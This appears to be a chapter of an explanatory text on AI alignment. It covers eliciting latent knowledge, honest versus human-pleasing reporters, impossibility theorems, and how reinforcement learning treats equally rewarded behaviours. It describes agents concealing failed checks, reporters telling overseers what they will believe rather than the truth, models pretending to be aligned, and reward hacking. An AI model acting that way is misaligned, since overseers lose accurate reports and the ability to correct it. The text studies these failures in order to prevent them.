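| Misquotes, conceals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
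| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each evaluator on its own gives full marks to four policies. Only two policies get full marks from both the human rater and the AI judge, the faultless policy and the one that conceals failed checks. Adding Model X leaves only the faultless policy with full marks. Adding Model Y instead leaves both, and so would adding ten more models like it, because they would only repeat what the human rater had already found.

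Adding the grades together can also erase differences between policies. With model X, a policy that only rambles and a policy that only conceals failed checks both get a total of 2, although their individual grades differ. Training that uses only the total doesn't favor the rambling policy, even if the developers would much rather have it. They can reduce this problem by penalizing concealment more heavily, but only if some evaluator detects it.

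Evaluators' blind spots usually overlap in part. Suppose each of three evaluators misses 20% of faulty reports. If their misses are independent, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the faulty reports get past all three. Suppose instead that 10% of faulty reports fool every evaluator and that the rest of their misses are independent. Each evaluator still misses 20%, but about 10.1% of the faulty reports get past all three. Adding evaluators with the same weakness cannot bring this below 10%.

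Reward models, human raters and AI judges are likely to miss some of the same differences, because reward models learn from human choices and developers often pick AI judges for their agreement with people. Judges built from the same family of language models may also share preferences, which is a concern with the reference judge in the creative-writing study. When Ding and colleagues used several judges together, the effects of a reworded rubric shrank but did not disappear.

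Evaluators can also exchange information before they grade. In the TASTE study, discussion appeared to help only researchers who were confident in their judgements. Agreement with other researchers rose from 59% to 68% after discussion among strong-confidence judgements, but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgements. Baig and colleagues found that discussion helped resolve some disagreements. It can plausibly do so when one person has noticed something that another missed, but it can't reveal a fault that neither had any way of seeing.

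### Correcting mistakes during use

An evaluator may not need to break every tie before release. In 2021 Paul Christiano described a "low-stakes" setting, in which no small number of decisions matters much and people care only about average behaviour over a long period. Developers can then keep training the policy while people use it. If a new kind of input exposes a difference that training had missed, the evaluator gives the bad behaviour a low score and training corrects it.

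This works well when the tied policies differ only on inputs that training has not yet included. For example, once users ask for 15% of numbers other than 80, a policy that always answers "12" scores lower than one that calculates the percentage. If training needs 300 wrong answers to correct the habit and each costs a user $2, users lose $600 in total, which may be reasonable given that nobody had to foresee every question.

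Accepting those 300 mistakes is no longer reasonable if one of them destroys a hospital's records. Mistakes that would be harmless one at a time can also add up to a disaster, because a model that runs as many copies can make thousands of similar decisions before the next update. And a policy might behave well while developers can still correct it and change only when they no longer can.

Continued training also does nothing about a difference that the evaluator cannot detect. If the rater sees only the log, an agent that hides its error messages gets the same good grades in its thousandth week as in its first. Christiano does not deny this in his reply. The low-stakes setting is meant to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective by removing the separate worry that a policy will fail badly on an unfamiliar input. Even when no single error does much harm, developers still need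 an evaluator that can tell a failed installation from a successful one.

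## How can an honest reporter and a human-pleasing one earn the same score?

If a rater can't tell from the log whether an installation failed, they could ask the agent that attempted it, which has the information because it processed the error message. But developers first have to train the agent to answer such questions, and the person scoring its answers doesn't know what happened either.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts that it uses in its calculations but that don't show in its ordinary output. They published the report through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. Researchers now call the problem ELK, after the title, and still use the report's main example to discuss it.

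### The vault and the diamond

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (devices that move its machinery). The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to combine the sensors and actuators to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them.

The system uses a neural network called the predictor. It takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

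Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. One sequence may keep the diamond safe while another lets a thief leave a convincing fake on the pedestal. If the two videos look the same, people give them the same rating, so the ratings don't steer the search toward the sequence that protects the diamond.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera, and they think it's dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

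However, the predictor probably contains the missing information, because it could hardly predict what a hacked camera will show without representing the hack somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

The developers can train the reporter only on cases that people can judge. To produce such cases, they let a weak AI operate the vault, so that its actions are easy to follow and any tampering is obvious. People watch the footage and answer the questions, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers. The developers hope that the reporter will learn to report what the predictor has inferred and will keep doing so in cases that are too hard for people to judge.

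### How each reporter finds its answer

To describe the possible reporters precisely, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Once the values of some variables are known, the rules of probability give the probabilities of the others. The predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions as known, then infers everything else, including the rest of the video. People have a Bayes net too, but with different variables.

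Real neural networks and people are more complicated than this. Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor could work this way at least some of the time, and that a reliable training method shouldn't fail when it does.

The honest reporter, or "direct translator", converts the predictor's variables into human ones. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The honest reporter finds the point where the diamond is, checks which human description covers it, and answers accordingly.

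The human-pleasing reporter, or "human simulator", uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Suppose a person starts out 90% sure that the diamond is safe, and thinks that a thief who takes it has a 1% chance of making the video look normal. If the video shows the diamond in its place, Bayes' rule gives

P(safe, given the video) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999

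so this reporter answers "yes". It does so even if the predictor's own variables place the diamond in a thief's bag.

The ten invented cases below show how each reporter answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" People can judge the first nine, which make up the training set.

| Case | What happens | What the video shows | Honest reporter | Human-pleasing reporter | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
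| 1 | Nobody comes | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The door locks before a thief gets in | The diamond on its pedestal, the door shut | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | A trapdoor catches a thief | A thief falling, the diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | A mechanical arm knocks the diamond down | The diamond on the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | A thief grabs the diamond but drops it inside | The diamond by the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
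| 6 | A thief carries the diamond out | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| 7 | A thief swaps the diamond for a lump of coal | Coal on the pedestal | No | No | No |
| 8 | The arm drops the diamond down a chute to the street | The diamond entering the chute | No | No | No |
| 9 | A thief tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | A crooked photo of the diamond | No | No | No |
| 10 | Obscure commands make the camera replay old footage while a thief takes the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes | None |
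| Training score | | | 9 out of 9 | 9 out of 9 | |

The reporters are in an unseen-input tie, so by the symmetry argument, a rule that used only their scores could not favour either. They disagree in the tenth case, which is the kind of case the owners wanted a reporter for.

If the tenth case were added to the training set and the same people labelled it, they would label it "yes", because the video looks just like the one in case 1. The human-pleasing reporter would then outscore the honest one, with 10 out of 10 against 9.

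### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a better training method by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a method, such as training only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A breaker then describes a situation where it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people produce the labels. The builder says what a good reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the situation is implausible or contradicts itself. If the objection fails, the builder must propose a new method.

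The breaker has to show that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and that the system has the information to do better. In particular:

- The model understands the question. It is enough, for example, that it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case involving the same words.
- The answer is clearly wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. If someone replaces its atoms one by one over many years, the case is too murky to count.
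- The model's other outputs depend on the truth. If it correctly predicts the camera's images only because it has taken the theft into account, it can't also be ignorant of the theft.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can find one plausible way it could fail, even a rare one. They chose this strict standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could break down soon after AI overtakes people, leaving little time to find new ones. It also lets them test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take. But a counterexample shows only that training could produce a bad reporter, not how often it would.

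### Three sources of better labels

The training set in the table contains only human judgements about videos, so a reporter that copies those judgements gets a perfect score. If the labels came from someone who knew more than the people watching, a reporter that copied the watchers' judgements would score lower. Christiano and colleagues examine three ways of producing such labels.

A simple way to make the two reporters score differently is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the observers. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. If the operator writes the labels, a reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong, while the honest reporter gets it right unless the trick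 also fooled the predictor.

However, a different bad reporter can still tie with the honest one. It can check the video and actions for all hundred weaknesses, using human concepts as well as it can, instead of copying a hurried observer. It then catches the operator's tricks whenever the predictor does. The reporters would still disagree if a more capable AI exploited something that no human understands, such as an unknown property of transistors that let it corrupt the camera's memory. The honest reporter would report the tampering, but a reporter limited to human concepts would miss it.

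In response, the developers could improve human understanding by training AI assistants to run experiments, propose theories and explain the results. The operator could then devise tricks based on the new science. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are capable and honest. A reporter limited to the old human concepts would get these new cases wrong.

Their counterexample here is about computation. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, and assistants might not be able to produce an understandable version of it with a similar amount of computation. For instance, training a network to predict how a protein folds could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why. A practical solution to ELK can't use much more computation than training the same AI system without it, because otherwise developers would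 be tempted to skip it. A reporter that reasons with the best science achievable within that limit would agree with every label the assisted operator can produce, but would still miss tampering that relies on anything beyond that science.

People might avoid this cost by adopting a model of the world that gradient descent has found. In a proposal called imitative generalization, an algorithm searches for the change to people's own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The operator would then use the new model to run the vault and label the results. If this works, people could understand more than ordinary science could discover for the same money.

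The best predictive model might predict the video from variables that don't match human concepts such as "diamond" or "thief", a problem known as ontology mismatch. People who adopted such a model could predict the camera's images very well but wouldn't know how to answer the question about the diamond with it.

Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as hopeless. They compare it to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our world. Writing the code might take a civilisation tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch it run might work out within a few years which parts correspond to everyday objects. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, but the researchers couldn't say in general how people would recognise it. Searching for it by training on labelled examples could again produce a human-pleasing reporter.

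Each of these methods removes some bad reporters from the equal-score class, which helps even if one always remains. The seriousness of the last counterexample depends on how different the concepts of powerful AI systems turn out to be from human ones. Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might reason mostly in human concepts, but that they might also become harder to understand as they surpass people.

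### A bad reporter need not copy anyone

By the end of this sequence, Christiano and colleagues have broadened "human simulator" to include a reporter that reasons as well as it can with the best model that people could understand. Such a reporter doesn't copy a particular person, and it might answer far better than any actual human.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that the name is misleading in another way, because it suggests that the reporter aims to look good. The reporter's important feature is that it works out the answer itself instead of reading it from the predictor. Many different reporters could do this and still answer all the training questions correctly. Because they learned only from questions that people can answer, they could not answer much harder ones.

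Removing flattery from the training data wouldn't help if the reporter never uses the relevant parts of the predictor. This wouldn't be ordinary ignorance, because the system as a whole would still contain the right answer. According to the post, though, the reporter becomes more likely to predict human opinions explicitly as more human biases show up in the labels.

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to join the game. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Prizes went to proposals that survived the counterexamples already known, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a new counterexample for each of the main families. Many proposals left the labels as they were and changed the training objective. (Penalties on the reporter's complexity or computation, which Christiano and colleagues had already considered, belong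 to the same approach.)

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the state of the predictor. In cases 1 and 10 the videos are the same, so the human-pleasing reporter has to give the same answer in both, while the honest one answers "yes" in case 1 and "no" in case 10. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers without tracking the truth. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

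Another idea was to train the reporter with a penalty for answers that change sharply between nearly identical situations. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. On the first attempt this takes a second, on the next half a second, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up entirely between two frames. The honest reporter answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human-pleasing one switches from reporting a theft to saying that all is well. The penalty fails if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. The honest reporter's answers would then jump too, and the penalty could favour a dishonest one.

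### What can be proved

The game relies on informal examples. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and its score.

They first distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives Y's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, that is, if for every alternative y′

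P_A(Y = y, given the observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′, given the observations)

where y is the agent's answer and P_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest, in every situation.

A football referee who relies on linesmen can be honest without being truthful. If linesmen who are right 99% of the time make a rare mistake, the referee's best guess is wrong, but stating it is still honest. Another referee might wrongly believe that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrule a correct call. That decision is also honest, although a referee who understood the world better would have let the call stand.

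Friedl and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, honest answers and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer, because its best guess is then always correct. Rewarding true answers could therefore lead capable agents to become honest, but developers can do this only where they can find out what is true.

The paper calls an agent "robustly capable" on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected score in each of them. In its Lemma 1, the same policies are best for both the objective that developers use in training and a second objective in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the second objective does very badly on the first. If training may output any robustly capable agent, it may output one that pursues the second objective in that new situation.

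The proof uses an agent that always does what is best for the second objective. In training, this is also best for the first objective, so the agent is robustly capable there and training may output it. In the new situation, it does very badly on the first objective. The CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level fit this pattern, with "reach the end" as the second objective.

For ELK, one of the lemma's objectives rewards the most probable answer and the other rewards whatever answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator is right about every training question, the same policies are best for both. The objectives reward different answers to any question outside training that the evaluator would get wrong. So training may produce what Friedl and colleagues call an "evaluation simulator" instead of an honest agent. This is their Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result in the paper's title.

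They use the name "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. In their example, a model learns to say whether code is correct, and an engineer labels all the training examples correctly. One policy predicts whether the code is correct, and another predicts what the engineer would say. The two give different answers when code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot. The same could happen if an AI judge or a set of tests replaced the engineer.

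### "May" is not "will"

The impossibility theorem applies only to training that is "indifferent between robustly capable agents", which means that, for all the developers know, training may output any of them. Under this condition, training may produce an evaluation simulator if the simulator earns the top score. The theorem's main contribution is to show that it does, even when the feedback is perfect.

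The theorem doesn't assume that training gives every top-scoring agent an equal chance. A method that produced an honest reporter 999 times out of 1,000 would still satisfy the condition, because it may output a dishonest one, and so would a method that almost always produced a dishonest one. The theorem rules out guaranteeing an honest reporter on the basis of scores alone.

The condition includes the words "for all the developers know", so it depends partly on their knowledge. If someone proved that gradient descent never finds the evaluation simulator in a certain setting, training there would no longer count as indifferent, even with the same algorithm. The theorem therefore does not rule out a solution based on inductive bias.

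Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. In the vault, this would mean that the AI has a variable for the diamond's location and that everyone agrees which one it is. The assumption sets aside ontology mismatch, the last obstacle in the search for better labels. The tie can therefore occur even when the AI has no alien concepts and an honest answer requires no translation. The theorem doesn't apply when no variable in the system matches the question, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be in that case.

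### When the labels contain mistakes

So far we have assumed that the human labels are perfect. If they contain mistakes that a reporter can predict, the human-pleasing reporter scores higher than the honest one because it copies those mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues call a mistake "learnable" if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. By their Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This conclusion is much stronger than that of the impossibility theorem, because we can tell from it how such an agent will behave, and it holds without assuming that training is indifferent.

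Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 training cases, a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy. People label the other 950 cases correctly, but they mistake the glass for the diamond in 30 of the 50 thefts, with no pattern that a reporter could use to predict which 30. Asked whether the diamond is still there, an honest reporter answers "no" in all 50 cases and matches 20 labels, for a total of 970. A human-pleasing reporter answers "yes" in all 50 and matches 30, for a total of 980.

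If the glass fools people only 40% of the time, the best prediction of their verdict is "no". Both reporters then give the true answer and score 980. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, usually lower both scores equally, as long as nobody can predict them.

This tolerance of smaller error rates depends on how training scores the answers. Many methods train a model to assign probabilities, with a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human label. Suppose that people misjudge a recognisable kind of case 10% of the time. A reporter that puts 99% on the truth then has an average loss of 0.47, while one that puts 90% on it, matching the human labels, has an average loss of 0.33. Training therefore pushes the model towards the second reporter, even though people judge most of these cases correctly.

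Raters probably often make mistakes that a model can learn to predict. In the experiments on misleading answers, raters with limited time accepted many wrong answers. A shared preference for a certain format can also lead most raters to choose the worse answer.

The theorem's proof concerns training questions that people predictably get wrong. A reporter could repeat the mistake about glass copies, tell the truth about everything else, and still earn the top score in training. That one dishonest answer makes it dishonest by the paper's definition, but it might still report the hacked camera in case 10. The theorem also covers only agents that earn the highest possible score, and real training often stops short of that, so a few human mistakes may not be enough to overcome a strong bias towards honesty.

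Christiano and colleagues had such a margin in mind when they set labelling errors aside in most of their report. They expected that a method which reliably favoured the honest reporter with perfect labels would also tolerate a few errors. They also thought it would be easier to reduce errors than to correct a bad inductive bias. Others disagree about which problem to address first. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that, for a sufficiently powerful system, the best way to predict human labels will always involve modelling the human who gives them.

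A smaller training set is more likely to be free of labelling errors. If training needs only 10,000 labels and people make one error in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that the training set contains no errors. At one error in 1,000, it would contain about ten. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest finding ways to train reporters on less data, but warn that some of these methods might favour the human-pleasing reporter.

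They also suggest that training penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, so that arbitrary human choices stop counting against an honest reporter. Their other suggestion is to have an AI critic point out ways in which the person might be wrong. If the person becomes unsure, the developers leave the case out. Leaving cases out does no harm as long as enough clear ones remain, but the method depends on the critic to raise the right doubts.

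A more recent proposal keeps the flawed feedback but describes the flaw to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave a language model one-digit addition problems with a user's answer to each, and asked it whether the answer was correct. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. In some runs the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and therefore how much the model would earn by agreeing. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a setting the model had never seen in training.

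With these descriptions, the rate of false agreement averaged 21.6% across nine runs. With ordinary training it was 47.9%, almost the same as the 47.4% before training. An even spread of *s* values would explain the lack of change, because accepting a wrong answer would then have earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. The descriptions broke this tie by showing when agreement earned less.

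Six runs learned to follow the description, while three kept the starting model's habit of agreeing. The task was very simple, and the researchers knew exactly how the reward was flawed because they had designed it. Developers who don't know which mistakes their raters make can't describe those mistakes so precisely.

Mistakes that look random to a weak reporter may also follow a pattern that a stronger one can learn. For example, raters might miss glass copies mainly late in the day. A reporter that could infer the time from the footage would score higher by answering "yes" only then. Even with perfect labels, the honest reporter can only tie with the human-pleasing one, and every mistake that a reporter learns to predict puts the human-pleasing one ahead.

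## What does reinforcement learning do to two behaviours with equal reward?

When honest and human-pleasing answers earn the same reward, the training algorithm can still favour one of them. In theory, training with a KL penalty does not change the relative odds of two equally rewarded behaviours. The plain gradient step used in most reinforcement learning algorithms for language models instead favours whichever behaviour is already more common.

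### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the training objective for a single prompt is

J(new) = Σ new(y) × r(y) − β × Σ new(y) × ln(new(y) / old(y))

Here y runs over the possible answers, old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained policy give to y, r(y) is the reward, and β is the penalty's coefficient. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short derivation of the policy that maximises this objective, which is a well-known result. Define a target distribution

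target(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the target into the objective gives

J(new) = β × (ln Z − KL(new ‖ target))

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore the target itself, so each new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). To compare two behaviours A and B, divide one probability by the other, which cancels Z:

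new(A) / new(B) = old(A) / old(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same. A model that started out giving the honest answer nine times as often as the pleasing one would still do so after training, while answers with lower rewards would become rarer.

Dymetman considers the case where β is very small and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All policies that always answer correctly tie when β = 0, but there is exactly one best policy for any positive β. As β shrinks toward 0, this policy approaches the "filtered model", which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the remaining answers scaled up to total 100%. If the starting model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%.

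The KL penalty depends only on the model's outputs for training prompts. It can break a tie between policies that earn the same score with different outputs on those prompts. But policies that answer every training prompt identically receive the same penalty and the same score, even if they differ on unseen inputs.

### How small an edge is enough?

Suppose the starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the honest answer, and the pleasing answer earns slightly more reward. The odds become even when exp(extra reward/β) = 9, which means the extra reward is β × ln 9, or about 2.2β.

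In the glass-diamond example, the pleasing answer matched 30 of 50 human labels and the honest answer matched 20. If each match earns 1 point, the pleasing answer's average reward is 0.2 points higher.

| β | Edge that makes 9-to-1 odds even | Odds after an edge of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 7.4 to 1 for the honest answer |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2 to 1 for the honest answer |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 54 million to 1 for the pleasing answer |

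A strong penalty for departing from the starting model can preserve that model's habits despite fairly large errors by the evaluator, but it also limits how much the model can learn from correct grades. With a weak penalty, a slight but consistent preference among raters for the pleasing answer is enough to overturn a strong habit of honesty.

The direction of the penalty matters too, because KL divergence generally changes when its two distributions are swapped. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy under the swapped penalty. Equal rewards again leave the ratio unchanged. With unequal rewards, the swapped penalty preserves the lower-scoring behaviour up to larger reward gaps. At β = 0.1 and starting odds of 9 to 1 against it, the pleasing answer needs a reward advantage of about 0.68 to reach 99% probability under the usual penalty. Under the swapped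 penalty, it needs about 9, by the paper's formula.

### One step of plain policy gradient

Real training takes many small steps and may never reach the best policy, and many developers leave out the KL penalty altogether. The simplest model of such training has one prompt and a softmax policy with a separate raw number, or logit, for each answer. Working out the effect on the average reward gives the gradient step:

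change in logit = step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose answers A and B both earn a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The average reward starts at 0.5, and the step size is 1.

| | A | B | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Change in logit | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Probability after | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The two correct answers, A and B, both receive 0.5 more reward than the average. But the training step multiplies this advantage by each answer's probability, so the logit of A, the more probable answer, rises more than B's. The ratio of A's probability to B's goes from 1.50 to about 1.58.

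Further steps widen the gap. If training follows this rule in very small steps, the ratio is about 2.25 when the failure rate reaches 10%, 4.8 when it reaches 1%, and 12.8 when it reaches 0.1%. A's probability approaches 1 in the limit.

The gap between two equally rewarded answers grows only while training is making both more common at the expense of failures. It grows more slowly as failures become rare, because both answers are then barely better than the average, and it stops growing when no failures are left. This is why GRPO does not change a 90-to-10 split when every sampled answer gets the same score.

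### The rich get richer

In July 2026 the research group Geodesic published toy models of this "rich-get-richer" effect. In one, a policy chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Geodesic followed the full gradient from five starting points, each with a different split of probability between these two actions, and whichever action started with the higher probability came to dominate.

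The proof that a lead always grows is short. The logarithm of the ratio of A to B changes at a rate of

(probability of A − probability of B) × (their reward − average reward)

The second factor is positive as long as failures remain possible, so if A starts ahead, the ratio keeps rising. Geodesic credits the first proof to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026).

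Geodesic then applies the same mathematics to motives. Suppose a model contains several patterns of thought, each with its own probability, and each pattern leads to good or bad actions at a fixed rate. A pattern's reward is the average reward of the actions it leads to, so two patterns that lead to the same actions in training have the same reward, even if they would lead to different actions elsewhere.

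To apply this model to the two reporters, let A be the honest one, B the human-pleasing one, and the failure a reporter that gets the training questions wrong. If A starts at 30% and B at 20%, the odds in favour of honesty grow from 1.5:1 to about 4.8:1 by the time 99% of training answers are correct. If the starting percentages are swapped, the odds in favour of pleasing grow just as much.

In Geodesic's simulation, three runs started with different mixtures of an "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern. Their training success curves were identical, but on new inputs only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well.

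The model assumes each motive has its own logit. In a real network, the same parameters may support several motives, so reinforcing one may strengthen another. Geodesic says its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures* describes a language model built to mix two policies, called Alice and Bob, and then trained with reinforcement learning on the set of questions that suited Bob. The probability of the Bob policy approached 1, and accuracy on Alice's set fell to 0%, although both sets contained the same underlying questions. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select an entire policy that the model already contains. However, Bob earned more reward than Alice on the training questions, so the experiment does not test what happens when two policies earn equal reward.

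Geodesic also suggests that training might slightly favour aligned motives. A model that is only pretending to be aligned will sometimes act on its real motive and misbehave. Pretence therefore produces good behaviour a little less reliably than real alignment does, so training may gradually reinforce the aligned motive even if it starts out much weaker.

### When the cheat scores higher

In another of Geodesic's models, an AI can attempt a task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack that always earns the reward. The reward is 1 and failure earns 0, so faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average and hacking earns 1.

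The starting probabilities can outweigh the difference in reward for a while. Suppose the policy is faithful 80% of the time, hacks 3% of the time and fails 17% of the time. The average reward is 0.67, so the advantage is 0.33 for hacking and 0.13 for faithful work. But a step of size 1 changes each logit by the advantage times the probability, so the faithful logit rises by 0.104 and the hacking logit by only 0.010. Faithful work then rises to 83% and hacking falls to 2.8%.

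Training changes direction once failures are nearly gone. At 98% faithful and 2% hacking, the average reward is 0.804, slightly more than faithful work earns, so each further step makes faithful work less likely and hacking more likely. In this model, following the full gradient always leads to the highest-scoring behaviour eventually, so a good start only delays the hack. Developers could still ship a faithful model if they stopped training early enough.

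A KL penalty could make the delay permanent. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 for hacking multiplies the odds of hacking by about 7.4. If the starting model were faithful 50 times as often as it hacked, the best policy under the penalty would still be faithful about 6.8 times as often as it hacked.

The delay can be extremely long. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Plain policy gradient makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty that stays anchored to the starting model does not prevent it. Because this is one constructed problem, we can't infer from it how often real training stalls like this.

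Huang and colleagues fix this by periodically resetting the penalty's reference, so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. The best answer then stays common enough for training to find it.

Resets also make small differences in reward add up. If training finds the best policy at every stage, ten stages at β = 0.1 change the odds as much as one stage at β = 0.01, so a reward advantage of 0.022 is enough to turn 9-to-1 odds into even odds. Exact ties in reward remain ties at each stage, but a slight bias in the raters would be applied ten times.

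### Chance

If two behaviours earn equal reward and start at exactly the same probability, the full gradient keeps their probabilities equal. But real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, which rarely include both behaviours equally often.

Suppose A and B each have a probability of 25% and the policy fails the rest of the time. A group of four answers contains A, A, B and a failure, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The group average is 0.75, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25. A gets a total of 0.5 and B gets 0.25, only because A happened to be sampled twice. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but this scales both totals equally.

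About 69% of such groups would shift the policy toward one answer or the other. The next group is then sampled from the shifted policy, so it is more likely to favour the same answer again. Geodesic simulated many runs that started from an even split and ended with very different mixtures of the two actions. The final mixtures varied less with larger batches and lower learning rates, which make the updates closer to the full gradient.

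Chance also weakens a good starting model's protection against hacking. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points led to faithful work at that stage of training under the full gradient, but a few sampled runs from the same points found the hack early and learned it. To be confident of the outcome, developers therefore need a larger initial lead for faithful work than they would under the full gradient.

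### Collapse among equally correct answers

The toy models predict that reinforcement learning will narrow the range of correct answers a model gives, even when they all get the same score. Researchers tested this in 2026 on problems with several correct solutions.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with GRPO on a grid with two destinations that earned the same reward. The agent could reach one by 35 different paths and the other by 7. It reached both early in training, but by the end almost every run finished at the destination with more paths. At first the agent moved at random, which led it to that destination more often, and training amplified the difference.

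d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark, ModeBench, whose checker records which solution the model used as well as whether it was correct. The tasks include colouring graphs, writing Python programs and planning with a limited set of ingredients. Their measure of variety is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions.

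Training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with each of three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of task reduced the variety of its solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. The largest drop was in Python, where the original model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

Chance in small samples does not seem to be the main cause. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained an even smaller model and raised the number of answers per group from 16 to 24, two correct answers still differed less than 1% of the time. A solution that has become rare is also hard to recover through training, because the model seldom produces it. A solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in at most 1.6% of groups of 16.

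Leading commercial models also show little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got every answer right, but its eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. This fits the prediction, although nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with its earlier versions to see whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the original ratios between equally rewarded behaviours, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this kind of collapse inevitable even with a penalty. Their theorem describes training for expected reward alone. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tests GRPO on a simple problem with 100 actions, in which two separate blocks of actions earn the reward. GRPO kept both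 blocks at every positive KL penalty tested.

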